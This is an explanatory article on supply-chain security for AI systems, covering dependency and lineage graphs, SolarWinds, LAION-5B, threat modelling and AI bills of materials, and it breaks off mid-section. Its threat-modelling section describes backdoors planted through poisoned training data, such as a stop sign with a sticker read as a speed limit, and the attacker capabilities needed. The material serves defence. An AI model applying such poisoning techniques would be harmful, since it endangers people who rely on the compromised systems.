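# Software supply-chain security for AI systems: finding weak components and certifying the whole

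## What a software supply chain is, and what AI adds to it

A software supply chain is all the components, tools and organisations involved in producing and delivering a piece of software. The phrase comes from manufacturing, where a car maker buys its brakes and glass from other companies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term slightly differently, for the activities of developing software rather than the things those activities use. The company that sells a product wrote only part of it, so its customers also depend on people they don't know.

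AI systems have a longer supply chain than other software. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft includes the usual code, libraries and programming tools, but also training datasets, the learned numbers inside existing models, and the hardware and cloud services used for training.

Suppose a company builds a system that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera as the aircraft comes in to land. The company writes some of the code itself. It also downloads libraries for handling images and running neural networks, starts from an image-recognition model that another laboratory trained, and buys photographs of runways from several suppliers. A mistake or deliberate alteration in any of these could end up in the system installed on the aircraft.

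### Dependencies and registries

A dependency is a component that another component needs. Developers usually list the ones they want, called direct dependencies, in a file called a manifest. Each of these may have dependencies of its own, which *Dependency graph data*, a help page from the code-hosting site GitHub, calls indirect or transitive. The developer of the hypothetical runway detector might name one image library and never learn that it needs a second library to decompress files, which in turn needs a third.

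Most of these components come from package registries, which are online collections of ready-made software, such as PyPI for Python and Maven Central for Java. A program called a package manager reads the manifest, fetches each package it names, reads that package's own manifest, and continues until it has everything. This takes one command, which is a large part of why people reuse so much code that they have barely looked at.

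A flaw in Log4j, a Java library that programs use to record what they are doing, showed how widely one component can spread. An outsider could run commands on a machine by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. In December 2021, Google (2021) counted 35,863 packages on the Maven Central registry that depended on the affected code. That was more than 8 per cent of the registry, whereas the median security flaw there affects less than 0.1 per cent. Only about 7,000 of the packages used Log4j directly. The rest, roughly four in five, depended on it through another package, and their maintainers often had to wait for that package's maintainer to publish a corrected version before they could fix their own.

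### Accidental flaws and planted ones

The Log4j flaw was a mistake by somebody who wrote a feature without seeing what an attacker could do with it. In a supply-chain attack, somebody alters a component on purpose so that the change reaches everyone who uses the component.

The standard example is SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software large organisations use to monitor their networks. According to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), from February 2020 Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service put hidden code for remote access into a file that SolarWinds sent out in its ordinary updates. The company estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the code and that the attackers went on to compromise fewer than 100. A US official said nine federal agencies were among the victims.

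Accidental and planted flaws call for different defences. Once somebody has found and reported an accidental flaw, a developer can look up which versions contain it and move to a newer one. Updating doesn't reliably protect against a planted flaw, because the newest version may contain it. The SolarWinds customers who installed the hidden code were those who updated promptly. Attackers used the same route against LiteLLM, a Python package for calling language models. Planted code may also be inactive at first. The code in Orion lay dormant for about two weeks after installation, GAO reports, so a customer who tested the update for a few days before adopting it would have seen nothing wrong.

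### From source code to release

Software goes through a series of steps between the developers who write it and the customers who run it, and something can go wrong at each step. NIST divides the life of a program into seven phases: plan, develop, build, test, release, deploy and operate. In the build phase, a machine translates the source code into a form that a computer can run and packages it with its dependencies. After testing, the release phase puts the program in a store of approved software, and the deploy phase installs it on the machines that will use it.

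Most teams automate the middle of this sequence with a pipeline, often called a CI/CD pipeline (for continuous integration and continuous delivery). It starts when a developer submits a change and takes that change through build, test and release. A pipeline's artifacts are the objects it uses and produces, such as packages, datasets and model files. The pipeline has gates at chosen points, and an artifact may pass a gate only if stated checks succeed. NIST advises that the automatic checks should support, not replace, a person's decision to release.

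The pipeline is also software, and attackers can target it. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a small program on a SolarWinds build server that watched for the server to start building Orion, then replaced one source file with a version containing the hidden code. The attackers took care that the swap would not make the build fail, since a failure might have led a developer to investigate.

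Two mathematical tools help to catch substitutions of this kind. The simpler is the cryptographic hash. A hash function computes a short string of fixed length, or fingerprint, from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit fingerprint whether the file holds one sentence or a very large model. Some different files must share a fingerprint, because there are more possible files than fingerprints, but nobody can feasibly find such a pair or make a file to match a fingerprint fixed in advance. NIST's definition includes both properties. A developer who has recorded the hash of a library can therefore compute it again after every download, and a mismatch shows that the file has changed.

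If a publisher posts a hash next to the file, an intruder who can replace the file can replace the hash too. A digital signature avoids this problem by using two linked keys, which are long numbers. The publisher signs the file with the private key, which they keep secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public key, as IEEE's *Digital signatures* explains. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this file and that nobody has altered it since.

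A digital signature does not show that a file is harmless. The tampered Orion file carried one. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* infers that the attackers probably inserted their code at an early stage, before the final build steps, which include signing, so SolarWinds would have signed the file with the malicious code already in it.

### Models, weights and fine-tuning

A machine-learning model is a function, y = f(x; w), with many adjustable numbers. For the hypothetical runway detector, x is a camera image, y is the position of the runway in that image, and w is the list of adjustable numbers, which engineers call weights or parameters. Programmers write f, a long sequence of multiplications and additions, in ordinary code.

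Nobody writes w. It comes out of training, in which a computer runs f on examples with known answers, computes the average error L(w), and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this step, often many thousands of times, until the error stops falling. A checkpoint is a file that holds the weights at one point in training.

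A pretrained model is one that somebody has already trained, usually on a large, general dataset. Fine-tuning continues the training from those weights on a smaller, more specialised dataset, without changing the formula. Someone fine-tuning an image model on runways does not have to teach it about edges, shadows and perspective, because the pretrained weights already capture much of that.

Most developers start this way because training a model from scratch takes a lot of data, computing time and skill. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) did so in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, to find reports of security problems among about 2.2 million online discussions by AI developers. They took distilBERT, a small pretrained language model, changed its last layer so that it would answer yes or no, and fine-tuned it with 723 posts that they had labelled by hand. It flagged 312,868 discussions, about 14 per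 cent of the total, though that share is rough because they tested the model on only 100 posts. Since 723 posts are too few to teach a network to read English, they relied on what distilBERT had already learned from somebody else's training run on somebody else's data.

Developers find such models in registries, as they do packages. The best known is Hugging Face, where Nguyen and colleagues counted 687,653 models in January 2025 with at least one download and one "like". A pretrained model is a dependency like any other, and it has its own transitive dependencies: the data its makers used and any earlier model they started from.

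### What a reviewer can read

Code and configuration files are text, so a reviewer can read them, and a standard tool can list exactly which lines differ between two versions. Reviewers still miss things, and many suppliers deliver only the built program without the source code. But if a program opens a connection to an unknown server, it contains instructions that do so, and an expert with enough time can find them.

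Anyone with a checkpoint can print out its weights, but nobody can tell from reading them how the model will behave. No single weight stands for "runway" or "ignore this obstacle", because the output depends on very many weights acting together. Comparing versions doesn't help much either. Ordinary fine-tuning can change nearly every weight slightly, so an honest update and a sabotaged one may both show up as millions of tiny differences. Researchers can sometimes work out what a group of weights does, but they cannot yet work out from a large checkpoint everything the model will do.

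The remaining option is to test the model by running it, which covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Suppose the hypothetical runway detector takes small colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each image has 150,528 values with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Nearly all of these images are noise that no camera would record, but the realistic ones are still far too many to test. A person who tampers with the model can also choose the rare input on which it will fail, such as a particular mark painted beside the runway.

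Hashes and signatures work on a checkpoint as they do on any other file. A developer can use them to verify that a checkpoint is bit-for-bit identical to the one a named laboratory released, but not that the laboratory trained it on sound data or that nobody interfered with the training.

Developers' experience seems to fit this. Nguyen and colleagues read 753 of the discussions closely and sorted the problems and fixes by the part of the system they involved. Fixes for problems with models and data were scarce and often indirect. The posts record what developers noticed and chose to write about, so they would not include well-hidden changes to a model, and the sample probably understates the difficulty.

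### DevSecOps, assurance and certification

In DevOps, the people who write software and the people who run it share the work and automate as much of it as they can, so that changes reach users quickly. DevSecOps adds security to every stage. NIST's *DevSecOps Practices*, a draft open for public comment until 9 November 2026, contrasts this with the older habit of leaving security to the end. A DevSecOps pipeline scans each change for dependencies with known flaws and for passwords left in the code, and verifies signatures, before accepting the change.

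When a pipeline passes all its checks, it produces test results, which do not by themselves amount to assurance or certification. Testing means running a system, or part of it, and comparing what it does with what it should do. Assurance is justified confidence that the system meets its requirements. It rests on tests, reviews, records of how the system was developed, and an argument for why this evidence is enough. Certification is an authority's formal finding that the requirements have been met.

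Suppose the hypothetical runway detector finds the runway in 9,990 of 10,000 test images. For assurance, its makers would also have to show that the images include night, rain and snow, that none of them were used in training, and that the detector on the aircraft is the same one they tested. An aviation authority would certify the detector only after examining and accepting this evidence. It could refuse despite the very good test score, for instance if nobody could say where the training images came from.

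Aviation is a good field for studying this last step because it has had rules for software since the early 1980s. These rules require more evidence the more harm a failure could do, on a scale of design assurance levels. Aviation also has separate rules for protecting aircraft systems against deliberate attack, so authorities already distinguish accidental flaws from planted ones. A learned component is hard to assess under either set of rules. The software rules were developed for code that engineers can read and trace to a written requirement, which no engineer can do with a list of weights. The security rules are hard to apply because a reviewer could inspect a tampered checkpoint and see nothing unusual.

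## Breaking an AI system down into components

Engineers need to know what the parts of an AI system are before they can check them. The usual method is to start with the finished product and work backwards. For each item, an engineer records what went into it, which program made it and what machines that program ran on, then does the same for each input. The engineer stops at anything the company made from scratch, or anything from outside the company whose origins it can't trace.

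Two engineers who separately list an AI system's components could easily produce lists that don't match. One might write "training software" where the other names two hundred packages, and both might leave out the photographs. A common scheme helps with this.

### Layers, artifacts and transformations

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, sort the software behind an AI system into four layers:

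- Data acquisition software collects, cleans and labels examples.
- Training software turns those examples into checkpoints.
- Inference software runs the trained model on new inputs. This layer also includes the tools that prepare a checkpoint for the machine it will run on, and the filters that block unacceptable outputs.
- Shared infrastructure is what the other three layers all use, such as build pipelines, monitoring tools and container images, which bundle a program with the libraries and system files it needs.

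Later layers can also affect earlier ones. Companies often add records from a deployed system to its training data, so a mistake the system makes this year can end up in next year's dataset.

Within every layer, Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish three things. Artifacts are the stored objects. A transformation is a process that makes new artifacts out of existing ones: fine-tuning, for example, takes a checkpoint and a dataset and produces another checkpoint. Infrastructure is whatever the transformations run on, such as processors, storage and cloud services. (All four layers have infrastructure in this sense, which is a little confusing given the name of the fourth.)

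Artifacts, transformations and infrastructure each need a different check. A developer can hash an artifact and compare the result with an earlier hash. A transformation happens once, and afterwards a record of it may be all that is left to examine. Infrastructure often belongs to another company, which may not let customers inspect it. The scheme also separates things that people tend to confuse. For example, a model registry is software and a checkpoint stored there is an artifact, so the registry can work perfectly while the checkpoint is bad.

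### How large the list gets

Cesarano and Monperrus also tried to measure a full set of components. They listed the jobs that software does in an AI system, such as scheduling training runs or storing models, and used a language model to suggest open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a laboratory's engineering blog, showed that it was used in production. This left 48 projects, at least one for every job, and they pinned each to a specific release. They used the projects' own package managers to find the dependencies, and counted lines of code, excluding comments, blank lines and generated files.

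The 48 projects depend directly on 4,664 packages, and on 11,508 once transitive dependencies are included. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages add another 309 million, for a total of about 392 million. Anyone who uses these projects therefore takes on nearly four lines of code from packages they didn't choose for every line in the projects. Shared infrastructure accounts for 51 million of the projects' 82.6 million lines, and a flaw there can affect every other layer.

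The count is too low because it leaves out some dependencies. For projects written in C or C++, Cesarano and Monperrus listed only the direct dependencies. They also left out anything a program loads only when it runs, such as operating-system functions and graphics drivers.

The figure is probably too high for any single product, though. The 48 projects represent the field as a whole, and the hypothetical runway detector would need far fewer. A package can also contain a lot of code that a given product never runs. The ratio of unchosen to chosen code is probably more useful than the total, although it also depends on the choice of projects.

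None of the 392 million lines is a dataset or a set of weights. Adding datasets and weights to the list requires a different kind of link between its entries.

### Dependency graphs and lineage graphs

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points joined by lines, which here have a direction. In a dependency graph, the points are pieces of software, and a line from A to B means that A uses B. In a lineage graph, the points are artifacts, and a line from A to B means that somebody used A to make B.

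A fine-tuning program is linked to the numerical library it uses in the dependency graph, while a fine-tuned checkpoint is linked to the pretrained one it came from in the lineage graph. Neither kind of link implies the other, because two laboratories can run identical training code and produce unrelated models, and one laboratory can rewrite all its code while continuing to build on the same weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights, but not if it shares only the architecture or the code.

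An artifact's ancestors are everything that went into it, directly or through intermediate steps. Its descendants are everything that somebody made from it, again directly or through intermediate steps. In symbols:

Anc(v) = {u : a path leads from u to v}

Desc(u) = {v : a path leads from u to v}

So u is an ancestor of v exactly when v is a descendant of u. An engineer who sees a model misbehave searches its ancestors for the source of the fault. If two models show the same fault, the engineer can start with their shared ancestors, Anc(v₁) ∩ Anc(v₂), which is usually a much shorter list. An engineer who learns that a dataset is bad searches its descendants to find everything that may need to be withdrawn.

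In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) looked for the sources of the datasets that developers use to refine language models after their main training. They started with 83 popular datasets. Programs built on language models read each dataset's documentation to find the earlier datasets it drew on, then did the same for those, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. The resulting graph contains 430 datasets and 971 links.

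One of the 83, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95 per cent of Omni-Math, a set of mathematics problems for testing models. The problems came in indirectly, through other datasets that its makers had added. Training a model on Caco-1.3M would expose it to over a third of the test, so a good score on Omni-Math would be weak evidence of its ability. The method misses any sources that dataset makers did not write down.

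*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that a single IBM language model, Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants on Hugging Face. If IBM discovered a fault in Granite 3.1, a forward search would mean checking those 146 models. Some might not have the fault, since later training can weaken or remove it. If the record is complete, the number of descendants is therefore an upper bound on how many models have inherited the fault.

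### Models with several parents

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that every model except the first has exactly one parent and that no model is missing from the record, so a model's ancestors lie along a single path. This works for repeatedly fine-tuned models if datasets are left out, but not for merged or distilled models.

Merging computes one set of weights from several, with no further training. The simplest way is a weighted average:

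w = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂, where α₁ + α₂ = 1

Every weight in the new model depends on both old models, so a fault in either may carry over, perhaps in a weaker form.

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher, by reducing the average gap between their outputs over a set of examples. Cesarano and Monperrus count both the teacher and the examples as parents of the student. The definition in *Economies of Open Intelligence* would exclude the teacher, because none of its weights pass to the student. The broader definition is safer for tracing faults, because the student learns to copy what the teacher does on those examples, including its mistakes.

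Cesarano and Monperrus contrast this with ordinary software, where they say each built file has a single parent. That seems overstated, because a program compiled from a hundred source files has a hundred inputs. Their argument about reproducibility is stronger. Anyone with the source code can, in principle, repeat a build and confirm that the listed inputs produce the file, but two runs of the same training procedure give different weights. If nobody recorded a model's parents when it was made, repeating the training can't confirm them later.

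Developers often don't record which model theirs was derived from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. The site's field for naming a parent model is optional, and nobody verifies the entries. An earlier study cited in the paper found that more than 60 per cent of models named no parent. The count of 146 descendants for Granite 3.1 is therefore probably a minimum.

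Researchers can recover some of the missing links from the weights themselves. Bin Adil and Aamir take a sample of weights from the same positions in each model. Let y be the sample from a merged model, x₀ the sample from the base model that its parents started from, and x₁ and x₂ the samples from two suspected parents. Then

y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀)

and a standard calculation finds the shares β₁ and β₂ that fit best. Subtracting the base matters because the parents are nearly identical to it and to each other, and only their small differences can tell them apart. For one merge with a published recipe, the calculated shares came within 0.011 of the true ones.

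The method needs a list of candidate parent models to start from. It reports a merge when adding a second parent improves the fit score by at least 0.30, but a model that is only a fine-tuned relative of one candidate can score about 0.25, so the margin for error is fairly thin. *Witness Overlap* (2026), which also works from weights, usually identifies a merged model correctly as a descendant of the original base, but it doesn't identify the models that were merged. Neither method detects distillation, because distillation doesn't copy weights.

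### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including the Stable Diffusion series. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory showed that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports 1,008 confirmed or likely cases, or roughly one link in six million. Thiel found them partly by comparing the images' fingerprints with those of known abuse material, and outside organisations verified new candidates.

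LAION, the non-profit that publishes the list, could deal with its own copy. On 19 December, it took down the dataset and the derivatives it knew about. Eight months later, it released a new version with 2,236 links removed, including Thiel's 1,008 (LAION, 2024, *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*). The 2,236 figure is an upper limit on the number of bad links, as many were probably dead by then.

Copies and derived datasets were harder to deal with because other people held them. LAION could only ask those people to compare their copies with the new version and delete whatever was missing from it. It also removed tens of millions of other entries from the new version so that nobody could use the differences to pick out the illegal images. The Stanford Internet Observatory acknowledged in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* that an open dataset is hard to clean up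 when no central body hosts the data.

Affected models were harder to find than the images themselves. Fingerprints can find a known image in a dataset, but a checkpoint contains no list of its training images. Thiel's report recommended withdrawing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible, which required knowing which models those were. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no software connected the dataset to the models people had made from it, so nobody could automate the search. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering the older version of Stable Diffusion. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, an older version was still available in August 2024, when Runway ML removed it.

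Cesarano and Monperrus use "traceability" for this missing ability to list and verify all the ancestors and descendants of any artifact. A later case suggests that little has changed. When the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found abuse images in another dataset, NudeNet, it estimated the dataset's spread by searching academic papers, and found more than 250 that cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. A paper search is a poor substitute for a lineage graph, because some papers cite a dataset without using it and most companies that use a dataset never publish.

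Better software would solve only part of the problem. A developer may have licensed data on terms that forbid disclosure, regard the training method as a trade secret, or worry that disclosing a data source will lead to a lawsuit. Cesarano and Monperrus expect that some of this information will be released only if contracts or regulation require it.

### A map of the hypothetical runway detector

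A single company can at least keep a complete record of its own part of the chain. For the hypothetical runway detector, the record might look like this:

| Artifact | Inputs | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runway photographs | Scenes at many airports | Suppliers' cameras and upload software |
| Filtered dataset | Runway photographs | Filtering and labelling scripts |
| Pretrained backbone | Another laboratory's image dataset | That laboratory's training software |
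| Fine-tuned checkpoint | Filtered dataset, pretrained backbone | Training program |
| Quantised model | Fine-tuned checkpoint, a sample of the filtered dataset | Exporter |
| Compiled flight code | Quantised model, handwritten code | Compiler |

The backbone is the pretrained network that supplies most of the detector's layers. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a small computer and runs faster. A common method divides each weight w by a scale s and rounds to a whole number, q = round(w/s). The computer then uses s × q in place of w. In this hypothetical system, a program called the exporter quantises the weights, using sample images to choose the scales. The compiler then turns the quantised model and the company's own code into instructions for the aircraft's processor.

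Suppose the company learns that somebody tampered with the backbone. The fine-tuned checkpoint, the quantised model and the compiled flight code all descend from it, so the company has to find another backbone, fine-tune, export and compile again, and repeat every test it ran on those three artifacts. It can keep the photographs and the filtered dataset, which do not descend from the backbone. It also has to rebuild and retest any other product it built on the same backbone.

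Suppose somebody tampered with the exporter instead. The exporter is a tool, so it won't appear among an artifact's ancestors unless the company recorded which tool carried out each step. With that record, the company can find everything the exporter produced, including this detector's quantised model and compiled flight code, and possibly many more files for other products. The fine-tuned checkpoint was made before the exporter ran, so the company can export it again with a clean exporter and doesn't have to retrain. The company's tests of that checkpoint remain valid, but they couldn't have caught the problem because the exporter ran afterwards.

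If the fault is in a library that the exporter uses, the company has to search the dependency graph for every tool that uses the library, then the lineage graph for everything those tools made. If the training program also uses the library, the checkpoint is suspect too.

These lists assume that each tool changes only its own output. But a compromised exporter could also overwrite the checkpoint if it has write permission. The company can rule this out if it stored a hash of the checkpoint somewhere the exporter couldn't reach before running the exporter.

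Cesarano and Monperrus would add the company's own decisions to the map, such as the test score that a checkpoint needs for release. Lowering that score can put a different checkpoint on the aircraft even if the data and training have not changed. They also warn that an original checkpoint and its quantised version often share a name. In the hypothetical company, a test report headed "runway detector 2.1" would not show which of the two was tested.

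### Using the map to look for weaknesses

A map of the system's components shows where a known fault can spread. In threat modelling, security specialists go through the map and ask what an attacker could do at each point, so that they can find faults nobody has reported.

*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, gave an early breakdown of AI systems. It described a generalised chain of five phases (planning, data acquisition, training, evaluation and operation) and went through them in order. One of its examples is a system that reads traffic signs. An attacker slips some altered pictures into the training data, and the system learns to read a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100. It still reads ordinary signs correctly, so the usual tests don't detect the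 attack. Such an attack is awkward to analyse one phase at a time, because it begins in data acquisition, passes unnoticed through evaluation and takes effect in operation.

In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) of Intel organise threat modelling around assets, meaning valuable objects that need protection. They object to the common practice of checking a product against one known attack at a time. Analysts who work this way must analyse the product again for each new attack, and they have to see inside every part of the chain, including parts that belong to other companies.

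They define eight types of asset. Datasets, model parameters, inputs and outputs are four of them, and the others include training settings and the results of validation. They also grade what an attacker can do to an asset more finely than "read" or "write". An attacker who can "contribute" to a dataset, for instance, can add examples to it without being able to see or change the rest. The analysis then has four steps:

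1. For each stage that the company controls, list the assets and the known weaknesses, and record what each weakness would let an attacker do to each asset.
2. For each asset that comes from outside, record what an attacker could have done to it before it arrived, and give reasons.
3. Build a catalogue of attacks, describing each by the least an attacker must be able to do, and to which assets.
4. Compare the records with the catalogue. An attack is possible if the records meet every one of its requirements.

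A fifth step chooses the defences. When researchers publish a new attack, the company adds it to the catalogue and repeats only the comparison.

Their worked example is a backdoor in a filter that blocks offensive advertisements. The attacker must be able both to contribute to the training data and to make small changes to the pictures that the filter later sees, because neither is enough alone. For the hypothetical runway detector, a dishonest photograph supplier would meet the first requirement, and anyone who could paint a mark beside a runway would meet the second. The company could therefore defend itself by checking the photographs or getting airports to watch the ground near their runways. It could also compare the detector's output with that of another instrument. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues mention a similar option for self-driving cars, where a laser sensor can be used to check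 the model's output without retraining the model.

In the second step, the analyst decides how much control to assume an attacker has over the components the company didn't make. Assuming full control would rule out every pretrained model, so the analyst can assume less if there is a reason, such as a record of how the supplier made the component, the supplier's reputation, or the fact that many people have used and studied it. The analyst writes the assumption down in the same form as a weakness found in-house, so that both go into the comparison.

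If these assumptions are in writing and a supplier later reports a break-in, the company can look up which of its conclusions relied on that supplier. But the reasons for the assumptions vary a lot in quality. For example, SolarWinds' good reputation did not protect its customers. An assumption that is too generous also removes real attacks from the result, and the comparison step would not reveal the mistake.

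Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues illustrate the method on a system that answers questions from company documents and on an assistant that writes code. They do not compare it with other methods in either example, so it is unclear whether the method finds more weaknesses or just organises them better.

### Flaws that lie between components

A system can fail even when every component in it is sound. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) quotes a definition of a vulnerability from the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that helps to manage reports of security flaws. The definition's possible causes include "unexpected interactions between systems" as well as software defects. The paper also gives the simpler example of a computer whose software has no defects but which is insecure because an administrator has let every user change the system's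 programs.

In the hypothetical runway detector, the aircraft's camera software might store each pixel's colours in the order blue, green, red, while the company trained the model on images in the order red, green, blue. Both orders are common, and each program works as documented, but together they give the model images with red and blue swapped. The detector would probably still find many runways, since much of a runway is grey, but do worse where colour matters, such as with red and white approach lights.

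An engineer who reviewed the components one by one would pass both programs. The two graphs wouldn't help much either. The camera software runs on the aircraft and the training program runs in the company's data centre, so neither uses the other, and the model isn't derived from the camera software. The two programs are connected only by an assumption about the order of three numbers, which ordinary manifests have no place to record.

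Cesarano and Monperrus note that mismatches in ordinary software tend to cause an error message or a crash, whereas AI systems usually keep running and return plausible answers. Some of their examples involve no mistake. Rounding the weights can change a model's answers on borderline inputs, and so can changing the software that does the arithmetic, even when the checkpoint stays the same. The hypothetical company's checkpoint and exporter could each pass their own tests, and the resulting detector could still miss certain runways at dusk.

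Checking every combination of parts isn't practical. The 11,508 packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted form about 66 million pairs, not counting larger groups. Asset-centric analysis does check combinations, as the backdoor example shows, but only those already in its catalogue of attacks, so it would miss an accidental mix-up of colours.

A more practical approach is to test the assembled system as well as its parts. The hypothetical company could run pictures from the aircraft's own camera through the compiled flight code and compare the outputs with the known positions of the runways. It could also give the original checkpoint the same pictures, in the colour order used in training. If the checkpoint does clearly better, the fault lies in one or more of the steps between the checkpoint and the aircraft, which the map lists.

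## Recording the components in a bill of materials

The hypothetical company's map of its runway detector has only six rows, but a real product may have thousands of components, and customers as well as engineers may want to search the list. Engineers therefore record components in a standard format that programs can read. For ordinary software, this record is called a software bill of materials (SBOM), and an AI-BOM also lists models and datasets.

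### What an entry contains

The US cybersecurity agency, together with agencies from 13 other countries, published the current official list of contents in July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has 17 data fields. Nine describe the document itself, such as its author, its date and the tool that generated it. The other eight describe each component:

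- its name, version and producer
- at least one identifier that a program can look up in a database
- its hash, and which hash function the author used
- its licence
- its dependency relationships, meaning which other components it needs

The identifier matters because two producers can give their libraries the same name, and one library can have several names. One common identifier is CPE, which *TAIBOM* (2025) describes as a standardised naming scheme for software components. Another is the package URL, or purl, which combines a registry, a name and a version. A hypothetical image library on PyPI might have the purl pkg:pypi/imagelib@2.4.1. CISA acknowledges that there is no universal solution to software identification yet, and asks authors to include every identifier they have.

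Authors should also record when in a program's life cycle they made the list, because its contents may depend on the timing. An SBOM generated before the build lists the dependencies declared in the source code, while one generated afterwards lists the components a tool could recognise in the finished program.

The 2021 version of the list covered only top-level dependencies. The new one covers all components, including transitive dependencies, and authors are expected to state clearly where they don't know something or are withholding it. But they may leave out files that aren't code. Weights and photographs aren't code, so the hypothetical company could apparently meet the US list without mentioning the backbone or any of its training data.

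### What an AI-BOM adds

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list for AI systems in May to supplement the ordinary one. It has 50 elements in seven groups. Thirteen of the elements describe models and ten describe datasets. The rest cover the bill of materials itself, the system as a whole, its infrastructure, its security measures and its performance in operation.

Like a library's entry, a model's entry lists a name, version, producer, identifier, hash and licence. It also describes the model's architecture and size, the kinds of input and output it handles, how it was trained and its known limitations. A dataset's entry includes where the data came from, how it was collected and labelled, its statistical properties and whether it contains sensitive material.

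The links between entries are less well developed. The working group puts a model's lineage, such as the earlier model it was fine-tuned from, in the model's general description. A program searching thousands of AI-BOMs for descendants of one checkpoint needs that lineage in a field with an identifier. The list does have such a field for relationships, which covers one component being "largely derived" from another, but the text explains it in terms of software. No element specifically records which dataset trained which model.

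### SPDX and CycloneDX

The official lists leave the choice of file format to the author. The two widely used formats are SPDX, hosted by the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. SPDX began in 2011 as a way to track licences. Version 3.0, released in April 2024, groups its fields into profiles, including one for AI models and one for datasets. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how they developed this AI extension. They compared it with regulations and ethical standards, mapped it to six industry use cases, interviewed practitioners and tried it in an industrial case study.

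CycloneDX gives each model a model card, a structured version of the documentation page that developers often publish with a model. The two formats overlap a good deal, but differ in the following ways:

| Information | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | Separate "trained on" and "tested on" links between entries | A list of datasets inside the model card |
| Parent model | A "descendant of" link | A list of ancestors in the model's pedigree |
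| Training settings | A field for hyperparameters | No field of its own, but authors can add custom properties |
| Test results | Metrics and decision thresholds | Metrics with confidence intervals, which can apply to one slice of the data |
| Safety risk | A grade: low, medium, high or serious | No grade, but fields for limitations and ethical risks |
| Origin of the data | Collection process, preprocessing, noise and the sensor used | Contents, classification, and who owns and looks after the data |

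For the hypothetical runway detector, SPDX has a suitable field for recording which camera took the photographs, while CycloneDX has one for recording the detector's score at night separately from its overall score. An engineer converting a file from one format to the other would have to move some of this information into free text or lose it.

A short CycloneDX entry for the detector's pretrained backbone might look like this, with the long fingerprints cut short:

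```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "manufacturer": { "name": "Example Vision Laboratory" },
  "name": "image-backbone",
  "version": "1.2",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/image-backbone@7d4e...",
  "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "3b9a..." } ],
  "licenses": [ { "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } } ],
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "task": "image-classification",
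      "datasets": [ { "ref": "example-image-dataset" } ]
    }
  }
}
```

The last field points to another entry in the same file. That entry would describe the laboratory's dataset. The entry for the fine-tuned checkpoint would list this backbone as an ancestor, so the file would contain part of the lineage graph.

### From a list to a decision

An SBOM becomes useful when somebody compares it with published security flaws. The main public catalogue of these flaws is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each one a number. Other databases add the products and versions that each flaw affects.

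Suppose somebody reports a flaw in the decompression library that the hypothetical company's image library uses. An attacker who gets the decompression library to open a specially made file can run commands on the machine. The company would respond in four steps.

1. It generates an SBOM for every release, so it already has a list for the version now flying.
2. A program compares the identifiers and versions on the list with the database, and finds a match. The company's developers might have missed it, because the library is a transitive dependency.
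3. Engineers work out whether an attacker could reach the flaw in this product. They find that the aircraft's camera sends uncompressed images and that the flight code never calls the decompression function.
4. The company publishes its conclusion in a form that customers' programs can read.

The fourth step is usually done with VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange). A VEX statement records a product, a flaw and one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. Here, the status would be "not affected", with the reason that the product never runs the faulty code. Without this statement, every customer who scanned the SBOM would find the match and have to ask about it.

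The third step is the hardest, because programs that trace which functions call which may miss calls that are determined only while the software runs. The answer also depends on the product. The company's training program might use the same library to open photographs from suppliers, and a dishonest supplier could send one made to exploit the flaw. The training program would then be affected even though the detector isn't. A list that covers only the software on the aircraft would omit the training program, so the company also needs an inventory of its own tools.

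A VEX statement is also only a claim by whoever publishes it. If the hypothetical company later switched to a camera that compresses its images, the statement would be wrong until somebody revised it.

### Why matching works poorly for models

Matching works for libraries because a flaw in a library is usually a mistake in particular lines of code. Someone can identify the lines, list the versions that contain them and release a version without them. None of this is easy to do for a checkpoint.

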